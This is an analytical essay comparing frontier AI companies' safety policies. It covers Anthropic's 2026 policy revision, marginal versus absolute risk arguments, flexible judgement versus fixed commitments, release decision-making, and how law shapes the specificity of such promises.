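Anthropic's earlier policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's Risk Reports must still analyse the absolute risk left after mitigations. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on an argument about the marginal risk its models add to go ahead, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe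 its efforts to push for regulation. When that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic also promises that if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

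Readers can correct for a marginal argument only if the company also publishes the absolute figure. Anthropic's rule is better than OpenAI's in this respect, although labels such as "low" allow only a rough correction.

### Judgement or fixed rules

The case for flexible judgement is that nobody knows enough to write good rules in advance. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power reached a dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because staff wanted to draw out more of the model's abilities; keeping to the deadline would have produced worse evidence.

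Relying on judgement can also make a company more careful. In early 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that the model had reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report, which its policy required only for models above the threshold.

Supporters of fixed rules can also cite Anthropic. According to GovAI, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before the next capability level. The 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with plans and recommendations. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He also noted, correctly, that Anthropic had always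 been able to revise the policy. But when a company revises a firm promise, critics can see when it changed and question the decision, whereas a company can start applying a vague standard more leniently without any public record of the change.

Fixed rules also matter because the people who judge safeguards are responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, which gives them a reason to find a safeguard good enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release and can do so without involving the internal safety advisers, though the board may reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

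The two approaches suit different questions. A precise rule about what a model will be able to do may soon be wrong, because such forecasts are uncertain. But a company can promise to check weekly that a filter is running on every route without predicting anything. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't conclusively call it a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

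The law currently gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises in their frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company can hardly break a promise to run "appropriate" checks, so it risks less by promising those than by promising weekly ones. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring weekly checks of every company, just as New York set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.
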